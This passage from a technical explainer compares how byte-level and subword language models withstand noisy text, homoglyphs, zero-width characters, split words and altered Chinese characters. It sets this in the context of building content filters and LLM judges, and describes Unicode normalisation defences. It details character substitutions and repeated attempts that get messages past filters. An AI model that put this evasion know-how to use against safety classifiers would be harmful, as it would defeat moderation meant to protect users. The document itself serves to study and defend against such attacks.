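ByT5 lost less in every row, and the same was true when the models answered questions about a passage. The gap is particularly wide for random capitals. There are 32 ways to capitalise the five letters of "prize", and a subword tokeniser may split each of them differently, whereas a byte-level model only has to learn which capital belongs to which small letter. (Oddly, mT5 did worse on random capitals after practising on them.)

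These two rows matter less for a filter than they seem to, because software can convert a message to lowercase before any model reads it. Dropped characters are harder to fix, and ByT5's advantage on them shrank to 2 points once both models had trained on the noise.

Xue and colleagues also tested the models on questions about tweets, which are naturally messy text. The smallest ByT5 scored 65.7 and the smallest mT5 54.4, but the largest versions were much closer, at 72.0 and 70.8. Tolerance of noise cannot explain the whole lead, because ByT5 also beat mT5 at summarising news articles, which are usually cleanly written.

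Byte2Word, a hybrid model that Lee, Guo and Qiu (2022) introduced in *Word-Level Representation From Bytes For Language Modeling*, coped well with repeated characters but poorly with random capitals. It first cuts the text into words, then computes one vector for each word from its bytes. They trained and tested it on noisy versions of MNLI, an English test of the same kind as XNLI. With repeated characters it scored 85.8%, almost as much as on clean text, while the subword model BERT fell from 86.4% to 78.8%. With random capitals Byte2Word fell to 74.1%, barely above BERT's 73.5%.

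The cause was how Byte2Word's software split the text before the model read the bytes. It also split words wherever a capital followed a small letter, as in programmers' names like "prizeMoney", so random capitals broke ordinary words into pieces. When Lee and colleagues added the random capitals after the splitting, the score was 85.9%. A model that reads bytes can therefore still have a problem very like fragmentation if another part of the system groups those bytes by a rule that noise disrupts.

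BLT also groups bytes, by how predictable they are. Pagnoni and colleagues compared an 8-billion-parameter BLT with a subword model of the same size trained on the same data. They used HellaSwag, where a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short passage, and added much the same five kinds of noise. On clean text BLT scored 80.6% and the subword model 79.1%. On noisy text BLT averaged 65.1% and the subword model 56.9%, a lead of 8 points. (The paper's table gives BLT's average as 64.3%, but the five scores below it average 65.1%.) The lead was 12.3 points for spaced-out capitals and only 4.4 for dropped characters, the same pattern as with ByT5.

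Their table also includes Llama 3.1, a subword model trained on about sixteen times as much text. It averaged 64.3%, almost level with BLT, and did better than BLT on spaced-out capitals. So the smaller subword model's weakness was partly due to a lack of training data. On this test, reading bytes helped about as much as training on sixteen times as much text. That is a large benefit for a developer with little data, but it may be no advantage over the biggest subword models.

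### Fourteen models that differ only in their tokenisers

ByT5 and mT5 differ in the shape of their layers and the amount of text they were trained on, and BLT has its own design, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of using bytes. TokSuite, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, comes closer to doing so. Altıntaş and colleagues took fourteen existing tokenisers, from ByT5's bytes to vocabularies of 256,000 pieces, and trained a new model of about 1 billion parameters with each. The models had the same architecture, order of training documents and starting values. Any piece of text shared by two tokenisers had the same initial vector in both models. Each model was trained on about 100 billion tokens, 40% of them English and the rest split equally between Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Persian.

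For the test, they wrote 40 very easy questions, such as "The capital of France is", with four possible answers each. Native speakers translated them into the other four languages and then altered them by hand in ways that real users might. With some arithmetic and science questions, this came to 4,941 items. The models did not have to write anything. For each possible answer, the researchers computed

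score = log P(answer | question) ÷ length of the answer in bytes,

and counted the highest score as the model's choice. They wanted questions that the models could answer in their clean form, so that any failure would be due to the alteration. The measure is the relative accuracy drop:

drop = (accuracy on clean text − accuracy on altered text) ÷ accuracy on clean text.

A model that answers 80% of the clean questions and 60% of the altered ones has a drop of 0.25. A negative value means the model did better on the altered text.

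Each name in the table below refers to a tokeniser and the small model trained with it, so the GPT-4o row does not describe GPT-4o itself. The average drop covers all eleven categories in the benchmark, including grammar, mathematical notation and styled text. The noise columns cover keyboard slips, scanning errors, missing letters or spaces, typos and, in English, look-alike characters.

| Tokeniser | Clean accuracy | Average drop | English spelling mistakes | English noise | Noise in other languages |
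|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| XGLM | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| BLOOM | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| ByT5 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Comma | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| mBERT | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| GPT-2 | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Phi-3 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
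| Gemma 2 | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Aya | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Tekken | 0.85 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.21 |

ByT5 ties with three subword tokenisers for second place. XGLM ranks where it does because its tokeniser normalises styled text. Without that category, XGLM would average 0.23 and ByT5 0.19.

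ByT5 had the smallest drop of any model on plain English spelling mistakes, 0.06 against an average of 0.14. It was closer to average on other English noise, losing slightly more than average on typos (0.17 against 0.15) and slightly less on missing letters (0.09 against 0.13). Its advantage was clearer in Turkish and Chinese. Its drop was 0.13 against an average of 0.24 for keyboard slips in Turkish, and 0.11 against 0.24 for scanning errors in Chinese. This fits the fragmentation account to some extent, because Turkish has long words with many endings, and one wrong letter can shift all the token boundaries in a word.

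Fragmentation does not explain the rest of the table well. If it were the main cause, tokenisers with large vocabularies should be affected most, since they store more whole words that a typo can break up. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that they tend to be, but XGLM, with 256,008 vocabulary entries, had a smaller drop on English noise than Phi-3, with 32,064. The number of tokens per word also did not predict how well a model handled noise.

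TokenMonster, the winner, also has a vocabulary of only 32,000, built from English text alone. Its algorithm looks ahead and revises its cuts. It also limits how many ways the same word can be tokenised, whereas Gemma 2 has separate tokens for versions of "hello" that differ only in capitals or a leading space. Altıntaş and colleagues speculate that TokenMonster did well because it represents words more consistently. If they are right, a better subword tokeniser can provide much of what people hope to gain from bytes, without the longer sequences.

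### How far the TokSuite result supports bytes

Small differences in the table are weak evidence. The English part has 1,180 items covering 42 kinds of alteration, or about 28 items per kind, so one answer can change the score for that kind by more than 3 percentage points. Altıntaş and colleagues also trained the Llama 3.2 model from two other sets of random starting values. The average drops of the three runs were 0.24, 0.26 and 0.27. ByT5's 0.22 is just outside that range, and only TokenMonster's 0.17 is far outside it.

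Measuring the share of accuracy lost also favours models that are weaker to begin with. ByT5's clean accuracy was 0.80, below the average of 0.84, and TokenMonster's was the lowest at 0.76. ByT5 answered 90% of the clean English questions correctly and lost 6% of that accuracy to spelling mistakes, which leaves about 85%. The model with Llama 3.2's tokeniser answered all of them correctly and lost 14%, which leaves about 86%. ByT5 therefore had the smaller drop but did not get more of the misspelt questions right. For an operator choosing a filter, the remaining accuracy matters at least as much as the drop.

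The drop can be misleading by itself. Altıntaş and colleagues applied a published method to the Gemma 2 model that computes exact byte-by-byte probabilities from a subword model without retraining it. The average drop shrank from 0.26 to 0.17, as good as TokenMonster's. But clean accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.65, so the model almost certainly answered fewer of the altered questions correctly than it did without the method.

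ByT5's low accuracy on clean text may well be due to the training budget. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, which amounted to only 100 gigabytes of text for ByT5 and between 216 and 477 for the others. Altıntaş and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that equal amounts of text would have meant very unequal numbers of training steps, which also affect performance.

A text-matched control tested this effect by training four models, with the tokenisers of Llama 3.2, Gemma 2, Comma and Qwen 3, on the text that the original Llama 3.2 model had seen. The Comma model needed 170 billion tokens to cover that text, about 70% more than under the fixed token budget. Its accuracy on clean text rose from 0.84 to 0.86, but its drop on noisy text also rose, from 0.22 to 0.24. Across the four models, the drop ranged from 0.23 to 0.25, compared with 0.22 to 0.26 under the fixed budget.

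Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that the amount of text does not explain the differences in robustness. That seems right for these four tokenisers, although the matched results are so close that little difference remains to explain. The control leaves out ByT5, for which the question matters most. Matching the text would have required about four and a half times as many training steps. More text might have raised ByT5's clean accuracy without changing its drop on noisy text, which would make the case for bytes much stronger, but nobody has run that test.

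Model size could also matter. Altıntaş and colleagues trained the Llama 3.2 model with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and the average drop was 0.26, 0.26 and 0.22 respectively. They infer that tokeniser choice matters more than model size, which may be true for styled text or missing accents but is not true for noise.

| Parameters | English noise | Noise in other languages |
|---|---|---|
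| 300 million | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 1 billion | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 7 billion | 0.09 | 0.14 |

The 7-billion model has a smaller drop on both kinds of noise than any of the fourteen smaller models, including ByT5 and TokenMonster. Finished models from the large developers, which train on far more text, do even better in English. Across twenty of them, the average drop was 0.06 on English noise and 0.16 in other languages. A small byte-level filter may tolerate noise better than a small subword filter, but a large subword model used as a judge could outdo both.

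### BLT and Bolmo on the same questions

Altıntaş and colleagues also tested BLT and Bolmo on the same questions. These are newer designs that group bytes into patches, and they were not among the fourteen models. Both gave disappointing results. On noisy English text, a BLT model with 1 billion parameters had a drop of 0.06, close to the 0.08 of Meta's own Llama 3.2 of that size. In the other languages, BLT had a larger drop than Llama, at 0.23 against 0.18.

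Bolmo, the model converted from Olmo 3, was trained mainly on English, so only its English results are relevant here. The 1-billion-parameter version had a drop of 0.23 on noisy questions, larger than that of any of the fourteen models above, and the 7-billion version had a drop of 0.11. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, a subword model that also answered 90% of the clean English questions correctly, did slightly better on the noisy ones.

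These models differ in their training data as well as in how they read text, and Olmo 3 is not on the list, so it is impossible to tell whether Bolmo inherited its weakness or acquired it in the conversion. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that models of this kind still learn where to split text from ordinary examples, and may split it badly when it is unlike their training data. Byte2Word failed in a similar way on random capitals. Another possible cause of Bolmo's weakness is the token vectors it keeps from Olmo 3, since a typo can change which token matches.

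The evidence that byte-level models tolerate noise is strongest for plain ones like ByT5. BLT's result on HellaSwag shows that models that group bytes into patches can tolerate it too, but developers can't assume that every such model will.

### Random errors and deliberate ones

All of these experiments measure average robustness, meaning how often a model is right when the changes to the text come from chance or from a fixed collection. Someone who wants to get a message past a filter does not pick changes at random. That person can look for the one change that works, so the relevant quantity is worst-case robustness, which can be far lower. For a model f, a text x with the correct label y, and a set D of allowed changes d,

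average: the share of all pairs (x, d) for which f(d(x)) = y,

worst case: the share of texts x for which f(d(x)) = y for every d in D.

A filter's worst-case score can never exceed its average score. There are 125 ways to replace one letter of "prize" with another (five positions, 25 letters each). A filter that recognises 124 of them has an average score of 99.2% for this word, but its worst-case score is zero because one version gets through. The designer cannot fix this by making the filter treat all 125 as "prize", because they include "price", "pride" and "prime", and the filter would then report many innocent messages.

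Xue and colleagues cite deliberate misspellings as a reason to test models on noise not seen in training, but they generated that noise at random, as did Pagnoni and colleagues. People made the alterations in TokSuite by imitating natural errors, not by searching for versions that a given model gets wrong. Altıntaş and colleagues point out that other researchers have run such searches against subword models and safety filters, with some success.

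None of this shows that byte-level models would better withstand a deliberate search for inputs that cause errors. A typo changes only a few bytes of the input, but nothing in the design limits how much that can change the output. A model may handle nearly every misspelling of a word and still have learned something quite wrong about one particular byte sequence.

Even a sender who knows nothing about the filter can get a message through by trying repeatedly. If a filter misses 10% of randomly misspelt messages and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of twenty attempts gets through is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Halving the miss rate to 5%, which would be an excellent result in any of the tests above, lowers that chance only to 64%.

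## Do look-alike and invisible characters still mislead a model that reads bytes?

Look-alike and invisible characters still mislead byte-level models, and the damage tends to grow with the number of bytes changed. A human reader does not notice a homoglyph or a zero-width character, but it changes the string that the filter receives. Reading bytes does not solve this, because a byte-level model gets no more information about how text looks than a subword model does.

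### Bytes do not describe shapes

In UTF-8, Latin "e" is the hexadecimal byte 65 and Cyrillic "е" is the pair D0 B5. These bytes don't show that the two letters look alike. Unicode lists the Cyrillic letters in alphabetical order and UTF-8 keeps that order, so the closest neighbours of Cyrillic "е" are "д" (D0 B4) and "ж" (D0 B6), which look nothing like it.

A byte-level model can learn that two characters look alike only from training data, such as web pages whose writers mixed up two keyboards. Otherwise it has to work out from the context that the strange letter in "you have won a prizе" must stand for an "e". It has an advantage over a subword model because the substitution leaves the surrounding bytes unchanged.

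| Version of "prize" | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Plain | 70 72 69 7A 65 |
| With a Cyrillic "е" | 70 72 69 7A D0 B5 |
| With a zero-width space after "i" | 70 72 69 E2 80 8B 7A 65 |
| Full-width letters | EF BD 90 EF BD 92 EF BD 89 EF BD 9A EF BD 85 |
| Mathematical bold letters | F0 9D 90 A9 F0 9D 90 AB F0 9D 90 A2 F0 9D 90 B3 F0 9D 90 9E |

The Cyrillic letter leaves four of the five original bytes in place, while a subword tokeniser would fragment the word.

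A zero-width space leaves all five bytes intact but puts E2 80 8B between them. A byte-level model has to learn to ignore these three bytes here. Such learning is possible, since the BLT models that Limisiewicz and colleagues trained on padded text ignored the dummy bytes almost completely. But those models saw padding throughout training, while a zero-width space in the middle of an English word is rare.

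The last two rows keep none of the original bytes. Full-width letters fill the same square as a Chinese or Japanese character, and mathematical bold letters are meant for formulas, though people also use them for decoration on social media. The last byte of each bold letter is the plain letter's byte plus hexadecimal 39 (70 becomes A9, and 65 becomes 9E). A model could learn this pattern given enough examples, much as ByT5 learned to match capitals with small letters once its training data contained random capitals.

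Homoglyphs can also replace every letter in a word. The Unicode Consortium's technical standard *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) gives the example of "scope" written entirely in Cyrillic letters. The bytes of the Latin word are 73 63 6F 70 65, and those of the Cyrillic version are D1 95 D1 81 D0 BE D1 80 D0 B5. The two strings share no bytes that a byte-level model could use to connect them.

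### Results for homoglyphs, zero-width characters and styled text

TokSuite includes all three kinds of change. The table gives the relative accuracy drop for each.

| Change | ByT5 | Average of the fourteen models |
|---|---|---|
| Homoglyphs in English | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Zero-width characters in Persian | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Styled text in English | 0.53 | 0.53 |

ByT5 did better than average on homoglyphs, as expected if most of the bytes in each word stay the same. But the models using XGLM's and Phi-3's tokenisers did better still, with a drop of 0.03 each. Normalisation does not seem to explain this, because Phi-3's tokeniser applies none and XGLM's applies NFKC, which does not change Cyrillic letters.

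These gaps may be partly luck, like other small gaps in TokSuite. If each of the 40 general questions appears once with homoglyphs, ByT5 got about two fewer right than it did without them, and the other two models got about one fewer each.

ByT5 did worse than average on zero-width characters in Persian. One possible reason is that it was trained on less Persian than XGLM. At the rates Altıntaş and colleagues measured, the Persian training text comes to about 11 billion words for XGLM and 1.9 billion for ByT5. Another is that Persian uses one of these characters in ordinary spelling, so adding or removing it can change the word.

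The same paper, in a passage about ByT5's strengths in Turkish and Chinese, reports a drop of −0.11 for the model on zero-width characters. That would mean ByT5 did better with the characters than without them, though an invisible character is unlikely to make a question easier. The two results are in opposite directions and both are based on few questions, so they do not settle whether bytes help here.

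The result for styled text is much clearer. ByT5's drop of 0.53 left it with roughly 42% of the English questions right, compared with 25% for guessing among four answers. Thirteen of the fourteen models had drops between 0.51 and 0.61. The exception was XGLM, with a drop of 0.11, which Altıntaş and colleagues attribute to NFKC. The models with Qwen 3's and Aya's tokenisers, which apply the milder form NFC, had drops of 0.57 and 0.58. NFKC preprocessing therefore reduced the drop on styled text far more than switching from subwords to bytes did.

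### Normalising text step by step

Ten of the fourteen tokenisers in TokSuite apply no Unicode normalisation, so a filter built on one of them would need to normalise text before tokenising it. Its designer could choose from four operations, each of which deals with different characters.

**NFC** makes sure that the same accented letter always has the same code points. It splits every composed character into its parts, puts multiple accents on one letter into a fixed order, and then rejoins the parts wherever Unicode has a single code point for the result. (The related form NFD skips the last step.) "Prizé" can be 70 72 69 7A C3 A9, or 70 72 69 7A 65 CC 81 with a separate accent, and NFC turns the second into the first. Without NFC, a search for the bytes of "prize" matches the second version but not the first, and a subword vocabulary can end up with two identical-looking tokens for "é".

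**NFKC** follows the same steps but also replaces compatibility characters, such as full-width and mathematical bold letters, with their plain equivalents. Unicode treats these as the same letters in a different style or width. NFKC leaves a Cyrillic "е" unchanged because it is a separate letter from Latin "e".

**Removing ignorable characters** is a separate operation. Unicode gives some characters the property Default_Ignorable_Code_Point, which means that software should normally display nothing for them. They include the zero-width space and the joiners that some scripts need. NFC and NFKC both leave a zero-width space in place. A filter should delete it rather than replace it with an ordinary space, which would split "prize" into "pri" and "ze".

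**The skeleton procedure** from the Unicode Consortium's standard is the only one of the four that deals with homoglyphs. It turns a text X into a skeleton as follows.

1. Convert X to NFD.
2. Remove all ignorable characters.
3. Replace each character with its prototype, the character or characters that it resembles according to a published table. Cyrillic "е" becomes "e", and "œ" becomes "o" and "e". A character that is not in the table stays as it is.
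4. Convert the result to NFD again, in case the replacements introduced composed characters.

Two strings X and Y are confusable if

skeleton(X) = skeleton(Y).

For Hebrew, Arabic and other right-to-left scripts, the full procedure first puts the characters in the order they appear on screen, which can differ from their stored order. This step has no effect on text that contains only Latin and Cyrillic letters.

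| Operation | Full-width "ｅ" (U+FF45) | Mathematical bold "𝐞" (U+1D41E) | Cyrillic "е" (U+0435) | Zero-width space (U+200B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFC | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| NFKC | e | e | unchanged | unchanged |
| Removing ignorable characters | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | removed |
| Skeleton | e | e | e | removed |

Applying NFKC before the skeleton procedure is safer than relying on the skeleton alone. The procedure uses NFD, so it converts styled letters only if its confusables table lists them.

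Suppose a message contains "prize" with a full-width "p", a zero-width space after the "z" and a Cyrillic "е". NFC changes nothing. NFKC turns the first letter into a plain "p", the removal step deletes the space, and the prototype table replaces the Cyrillic letter. The bytes become 70 72 69 7A 65 only after all three steps.

### Does mapping look-alikes help a real detector?

Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, found that replacing letters with look-alike characters cut the detection rate of a subword-based detector of AI-written text from 100% to 59%. NFKC normalisation did not improve the rate, but mapping common look-alikes to Latin letters before tokenisation raised it to 98%.

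This agrees with the table above and is the most direct evidence that a filter can repair homoglyphs before a model sees them, but it comes from one detector and only English text. Creanga and Dinu also made the mapping table themselves. It probably covers the same characters they used for the substitutions, in which case the test overstates how well the table works, because a sender could pick a character that it lacks.

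Their detector also wrongly labelled 76% of human-written research abstracts as machine-written at its normal threshold. Mapping look-alikes back to ordinary characters restores the detector's decision on the plain text, whether or not that decision was right.

The same paper tested a second detector, which extracts the verbs from a text and then analyses their sequence. Heavy substitution changed about 70% of the extracted verbs, but extraction failed outright on only about 5% of the texts, so the next stage received wrong input with no warning. This is a good reason to normalise text at the start of a filter, before any component splits or analyses it.

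### What normalisation can damage

Nearly all the characters that normalisation changes have legitimate uses. A Russian speaker types Cyrillic "е" because it is the correct letter. The skeleton procedure turns the Russian word "сор" (litter) into the English word "cop", so a filter with "cop" on its word list would flag innocent Russian messages. The Unicode Consortium warns that checks for words with a look-alike in another script are likely to flag many legitimate strings in both Latin and Cyrillic.

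Removing invisible characters can also change a word's meaning. In the consortium's Persian example, a string of letters means "names of", but with a zero-width non-joiner (U+200C) before the last two letters it means "a letter". Readers can see the non-joiner's effect because it stops two letters from connecting. In Sinhala, the first part of "Sri Lanka" needs a zero-width joiner (U+200D) to look right.

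A filter can keep some joiners and delete others. For identifiers, such as user names and domain names, the Unicode Consortium recommends that software which allows joiners accept them only where they are needed. These places are between two letters that would otherwise connect, as in Persian, and in particular letter combinations in South Asian scripts. Latin letters meet neither condition, so a filter can safely delete a joiner inside "prize" while keeping the one in the Persian word. The rule is imperfect, since most of the Tamil sequences it allows look the same with or without the joiner.

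NFKC damages mathematical notation. It turns superscript digits into ordinary ones, so 2⁵ (32) becomes 25. It also removes the difference between bold and plain letters, which in many formulas distinguishes vectors from numbers.

The main damage to program code comes from the skeleton procedure. It replaces the digit "1" with its prototype, a small "l", so the variable names "x1" and "xl" become identical. Some tokenisers, such as XGLM's, also reduce every run of spaces, tabs and line breaks to a single space. A model may not be able to interpret code in this form, because the layout of a program can be part of its meaning.

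NFKC can also limit what a model can write. Altıntaş and colleagues point out that XGLM's tokeniser cannot faithfully represent styled characters, so the model cannot produce them either. This matters little for a filter that only outputs a label, but it matters for a chatbot asked for a formula.

### Filtering a copy and keeping the original

Most of these problems are avoidable if the filter normalises a copy and leaves the original unchanged. The mail server then delivers the Persian word with its joiner and the formula with its raised 5. This approach particularly suits the skeleton procedure, because the Unicode Consortium likens a skeleton to a hash code, which programs compute for comparison, and does not intend it for display.

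A filter for the word "prize" might work as follows.

1. Store the message as it arrived.
2. Make a copy, apply NFKC, remove the ignorable characters and compute the skeleton. For each character of the copy, record which character of the original it came from.
3. Put every entry on the word list through the same steps.
4. Search both the original and the copy, and use the recorded positions to show a reviewer where in the original a match lies.

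The third step is easy to forget, and the two Unicode methods do not always agree. The developer paultendo gives an example in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. NFKC turns the full-width and mathematical bold versions of capital "I" into a plain "I", but the prototype table turns them into a small "l". "PRIZE" in mathematical bold capitals therefore has the skeleton "PRlZE", and the word list entry has to go through the same procedure to match it.

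Converting capitals to lowercase adds another complication. If the filter lowercases the text after computing the skeleton, "PRlZE" becomes "prlze" and no longer matches "prize". If it lowercases the text first, it misses look-alikes that exist only among capitals. For example, Cyrillic "Н" looks like Latin "H", but its lowercase form "н" does not look like "h". Neither order handles every case, so a cautious designer would make one copy each way and search both.

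The table also changes between Unicode versions, and skeletons can change with it, so an operator who updates the table has to recompute the stored skeletons of the word list. According to the Unicode Consortium's *BETA Unicode® 18.0.0*, the version planned for September 2026 adds 13,047 characters, and some of them may well resemble older ones.

A copy protects the original from damage but does not prevent false alarms, because "Сор" still becomes "cop" in the copy. If checking the original wrongly flags 1% of innocent messages and checking the copy also wrongly flags 1%, the two checks together wrongly flag between 1% and 2%, depending on how much they overlap.

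One way to reduce these errors is to map look-alikes only in words that mix scripts. The Unicode Consortium defines a test for this. Each character c has a set S(c) of scripts in which people use it, and the scripts of a word are those that all its characters share:

scripts(word) = S(c₁) ∩ S(c₂) ∩ … ∩ S(cₙ).

Digits and common punctuation count as belonging to every script, and the combination of scripts in ordinary Japanese counts as one. In "prizе", the first four letters are Latin and the last is Cyrillic. The set of scripts they share is empty, so the filter maps the last letter to "e". All the letters of "сор" are Cyrillic, so the filter leaves the word alone. The filter should test each word rather than the whole message, since people often use two languages in one message. It should also split words at hyphens, or it will report "USB-кабель", an ordinary Russian term for a USB cable.

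The test misses words like the all-Cyrillic "scope" because they contain only one script. Context is a better guide for these words. The consortium's example is "circle", which also has a Cyrillic look-alike. The Cyrillic version is unremarkable in a Russian domain name but suspicious before ".com". Similarly, a filter could compute the skeleton of a lone Cyrillic word in an English message and skip this step for a message entirely in Russian.

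The best copy also depends on the kind of filter. A word list can use full skeletons because its entries and the message only need to match each other. A trained classifier has learned from normal text and may do badly on skeletons, in which digits have turned into letters. It would probably do better with NFKC and the mapping of mixed-script words, or after training on text processed in the same way as the messages it will classify. This also applies to a byte-level classifier, because turning a "1" into an "l" changes the byte it reads.

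### Altered Chinese characters

In Chinese, a writer can disguise a character by splitting it into its parts. The character 加 ("add") has 力 ("strength") on the left and 口 ("mouth") on the right, so 力口 still looks much like 加 to a reader. The writer can also replace the parts with similar-looking symbols from another script, such as the Japanese letters カ and ロ.

Unicode's tables may not help much when a writer splits a Chinese character into its parts, such as 加 into 力口. NFKC does not join the two characters into 加. The skeleton procedure could treat 力口 as a look-alike of 加 only if its table mapped 加 to those two characters, as it maps "œ" to "o" and "e". Chinese has tens of thousands of characters, and a writer can split many of them in more than one way.

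The bytes carry a little information about shape in this case, because Unicode groups Chinese characters by a main component. 加 is E5 8A A0 and 力 is E5 8A 9B, so they share their first two bytes. But 口 is E5 8F A3, the Japanese letters begin with E3, and many characters that look quite different from 加 also begin with E5 8A.

*SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how such changes affect language models used as judges. Twelve models from six developers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, assigned each of 980 Chinese texts, some harmful and some not, to one of four categories. The models then judged versions in which some characters had been taken apart or imitated. Two people who saw 572 of the altered forms without context named the original character 99% of the time, so the text was still readable.

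Across 176,916 comparisons between an original text and its altered version, the models were still right on the altered version in 75.7% of the cases they had got right on the original. The share of harmful texts they missed rose by 6.1 percentage points, and the share of acceptable texts they wrongly labelled harmful rose by 4.7 points.

Overall accuracy fell by only 5.0 points, despite the loss of a quarter of the correct decisions, because other decisions changed from wrong to right. Suppose a model judges 65 of 100 originals correctly, which is about the average in a smaller, more strictly balanced set of 157 texts. It keeps 49 of those correct decisions after the change. To end up with 60 correct answers, it must also get 11 texts right that it had got wrong before. Some of this instability probably comes from texts that are hard to classify in any form. Human annotators also often disagreed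 about the categories before they settled their differences.

The models kept 77.3% of their correct decisions when only the words that determined the category were altered, 81.6% when only the surrounding text was altered, and 68.3% when both were.

The results also depended on whether the models received the altered versions as text or as images. In the balanced set, models that read them as text kept 83.6% of their correct decisions when characters were taken apart, but only 76.2% when symbols from other scripts imitated the parts. The ten models that could also read images, when given a picture of the text, kept 78.1% with characters taken apart and 80.7% with imitated parts. The picture probably helped with imitated parts because it shows the shapes that code points and bytes leave out. But reading from an image introduces errors of its own, and the models did worse with pictures than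 with text when characters had been taken apart.

Warning the models about unusual characters raised the share of decisions they kept by only 1 to 1.5 percentage points. Each model also had to write down what it saw and what the message meant. Some errors came from misreading the characters and some from reconstructing the message incorrectly, but many models recovered the message and still put it in the wrong category, which better input can't fix.

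None of the twelve models is known to be byte-level, so SinoGlyphBench does not show whether reading bytes would help. A large benefit seems unlikely where all of a character's bytes have been replaced. A filter for Chinese would more likely need training examples of the altered forms. It also could not block all odd-looking text, since Wang and colleagues point out that dialect, mixed scripts and playful typography are not harmful in themselves.

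## What happens when a word is split by spaces or punctuation?

Splitting a word causes particular problems for subword models, because their tokenisers cannot join letters across a space. A byte-level model still receives the original letters in order, with extra bytes between them. It can learn to recognise the word despite those bytes, but tests so far suggest that it must first be trained on split text. A filter can use an unusually high number of tokens as a sign that a message may be disguised, but ordinary messages in many languages also break into unusually many tokens.

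### Letters that cannot merge

Before merging characters into tokens, most tokenisers split the text at spaces, a step called pre-tokenisation. This splits "p r i z e" into five pieces of one letter each. Merging happens only within a piece, so the token for "prize" can't appear, however large the vocabulary is.

| Text | Tokens, leaving out the spaces |
|---|---|
| prize | prize |
| pri ze | pri, ze |
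| p r i z e | p, r, i, z, e |
| p-r-i-z-e | p, -, r, -, i, -, z, -, e |

The last row applies if the vocabulary includes a hyphen and the tokeniser also cuts at punctuation, as many do. GPT-2's tokeniser, for example, cuts wherever the text changes between letters, digits and punctuation.

When "prize" is split into separate letters, a subword model still receives all five in the right order. But in the training data, "prize" nearly always appeared as one token with its own vector, so training did little to link the five separate tokens to the same meaning.

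Moving a single space can also split a word. Altıntaş and colleagues give the example of the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" ("day count") typed as "güns ayısı".

| Tokeniser | "gün sayısı" | "güns ayısı" |
|---|---|---|
| mBERT | gün, sayısı | gün, s, ay, ısı |
| Llama 3.2 | gün, sayısı | gü, ns, ay, ısı |
| GPT-4o | g, ün, say, ısı | gün, s, ay, ısı |

The first two tokenisers split the misspelt phrase into four fragments instead of two familiar tokens. One fragment, "ay", is the Turkish word for "month". GPT-4o's tokeniser splits both the correct and the misspelt phrase, but keeps "gün" whole only in the misspelt one. In UTF-8, the misspelling swaps the space (20) and the "s" (73) and leaves the other eleven bytes unchanged.

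Altıntaş and colleagues take this as a sign that bytes are more resilient. But the example only shows how the input changes, and their results for missing spaces are mixed. ByT5's relative accuracy drop was 0.18 in English, compared with an average of 0.17 for all fourteen models. For Chinese written in Latin letters, it was 0.43, compared with an average of 0.53.

### Reading through the spaces

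A byte-level model receives "p r i z e" as 70 20 72 20 69 20 7A 20 65. To recover the word, it has to ignore every 20. The design suggests that this should be easier than the subword model's task, because a byte-level model always assembles "prize" from these five letters and may be able to reuse what it has learned. But 20 normally marks the end of a word, so the model has to learn when to ignore it. The dummy bytes that Limisiewicz and colleagues inserted into their training text, by contrast, had no other meaning.

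BLT can join separated letters into a word when asked. In one test, Pagnoni and colleagues gave models a spelled-out word and asked for its normal form. BLT got 99.9% right, and the subword model trained on the same data got 30.1%. Llama 3.1 got only 3.6% despite far more training, so the wording of the prompt probably accounts for some of the gap. Pagnoni and colleagues acknowledge that subword models might do better with different prompts.

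A filter, however, has to understand a split message without being told that it is split. HellaSwag, the test of plausible continuations, comes closer to testing this. Its spaced-out version also puts every letter in capitals, so comparing it with the version that only has capitals gives a rough idea of how much the spaces reduce performance.

| Model | All capitals | Spaced-out capitals | Difference |
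|---|---|---|---|
| BLT | 77.3 | 57.9 | 19.4 |
| Subword model, same data | 72.9 | 45.6 | 27.3 |
| Llama 3.1, about sixteen times the data | 76.5 | 61.3 | 15.2 |

The spaces lowered BLT's score less than its direct competitor's but more than Llama 3.1's. All three scores are somewhat inflated because they average over runs in which the passage, the possible endings or both were altered, so part of the text was often unaltered.

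TokSuite's results are much worse. It includes styles named "Spaced" and "Hyphenated", which presumably put a space or a hyphen between letters. ByT5's drop was 0.69 on spaced text and 0.67 on hyphenated text, compared with averages of 0.64 and 0.67. On spaced text, ByT5 got about 28% of the questions right, when guessing would give 25%. TokenMonster, which has no pre-tokenisation and can learn tokens that cross spaces, did no better, with drops of 0.66 and 0.69. So removing pre-tokenisation is not enough if the model has rarely seen text in this form.

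Training on split text helps byte-level models more than token-based ones. In the XNLI experiments by Xue and colleagues, training on capital letters separated by spaces removed most of ByT5's drop in accuracy but hardly any of mT5's. *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) reports a similar result on HellaSwag. After ten rounds of training on noisy text, a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters still scored 46.6% on spaced-out letters, while a byte-level model converted from it rose from 48.8% to 56.1%.

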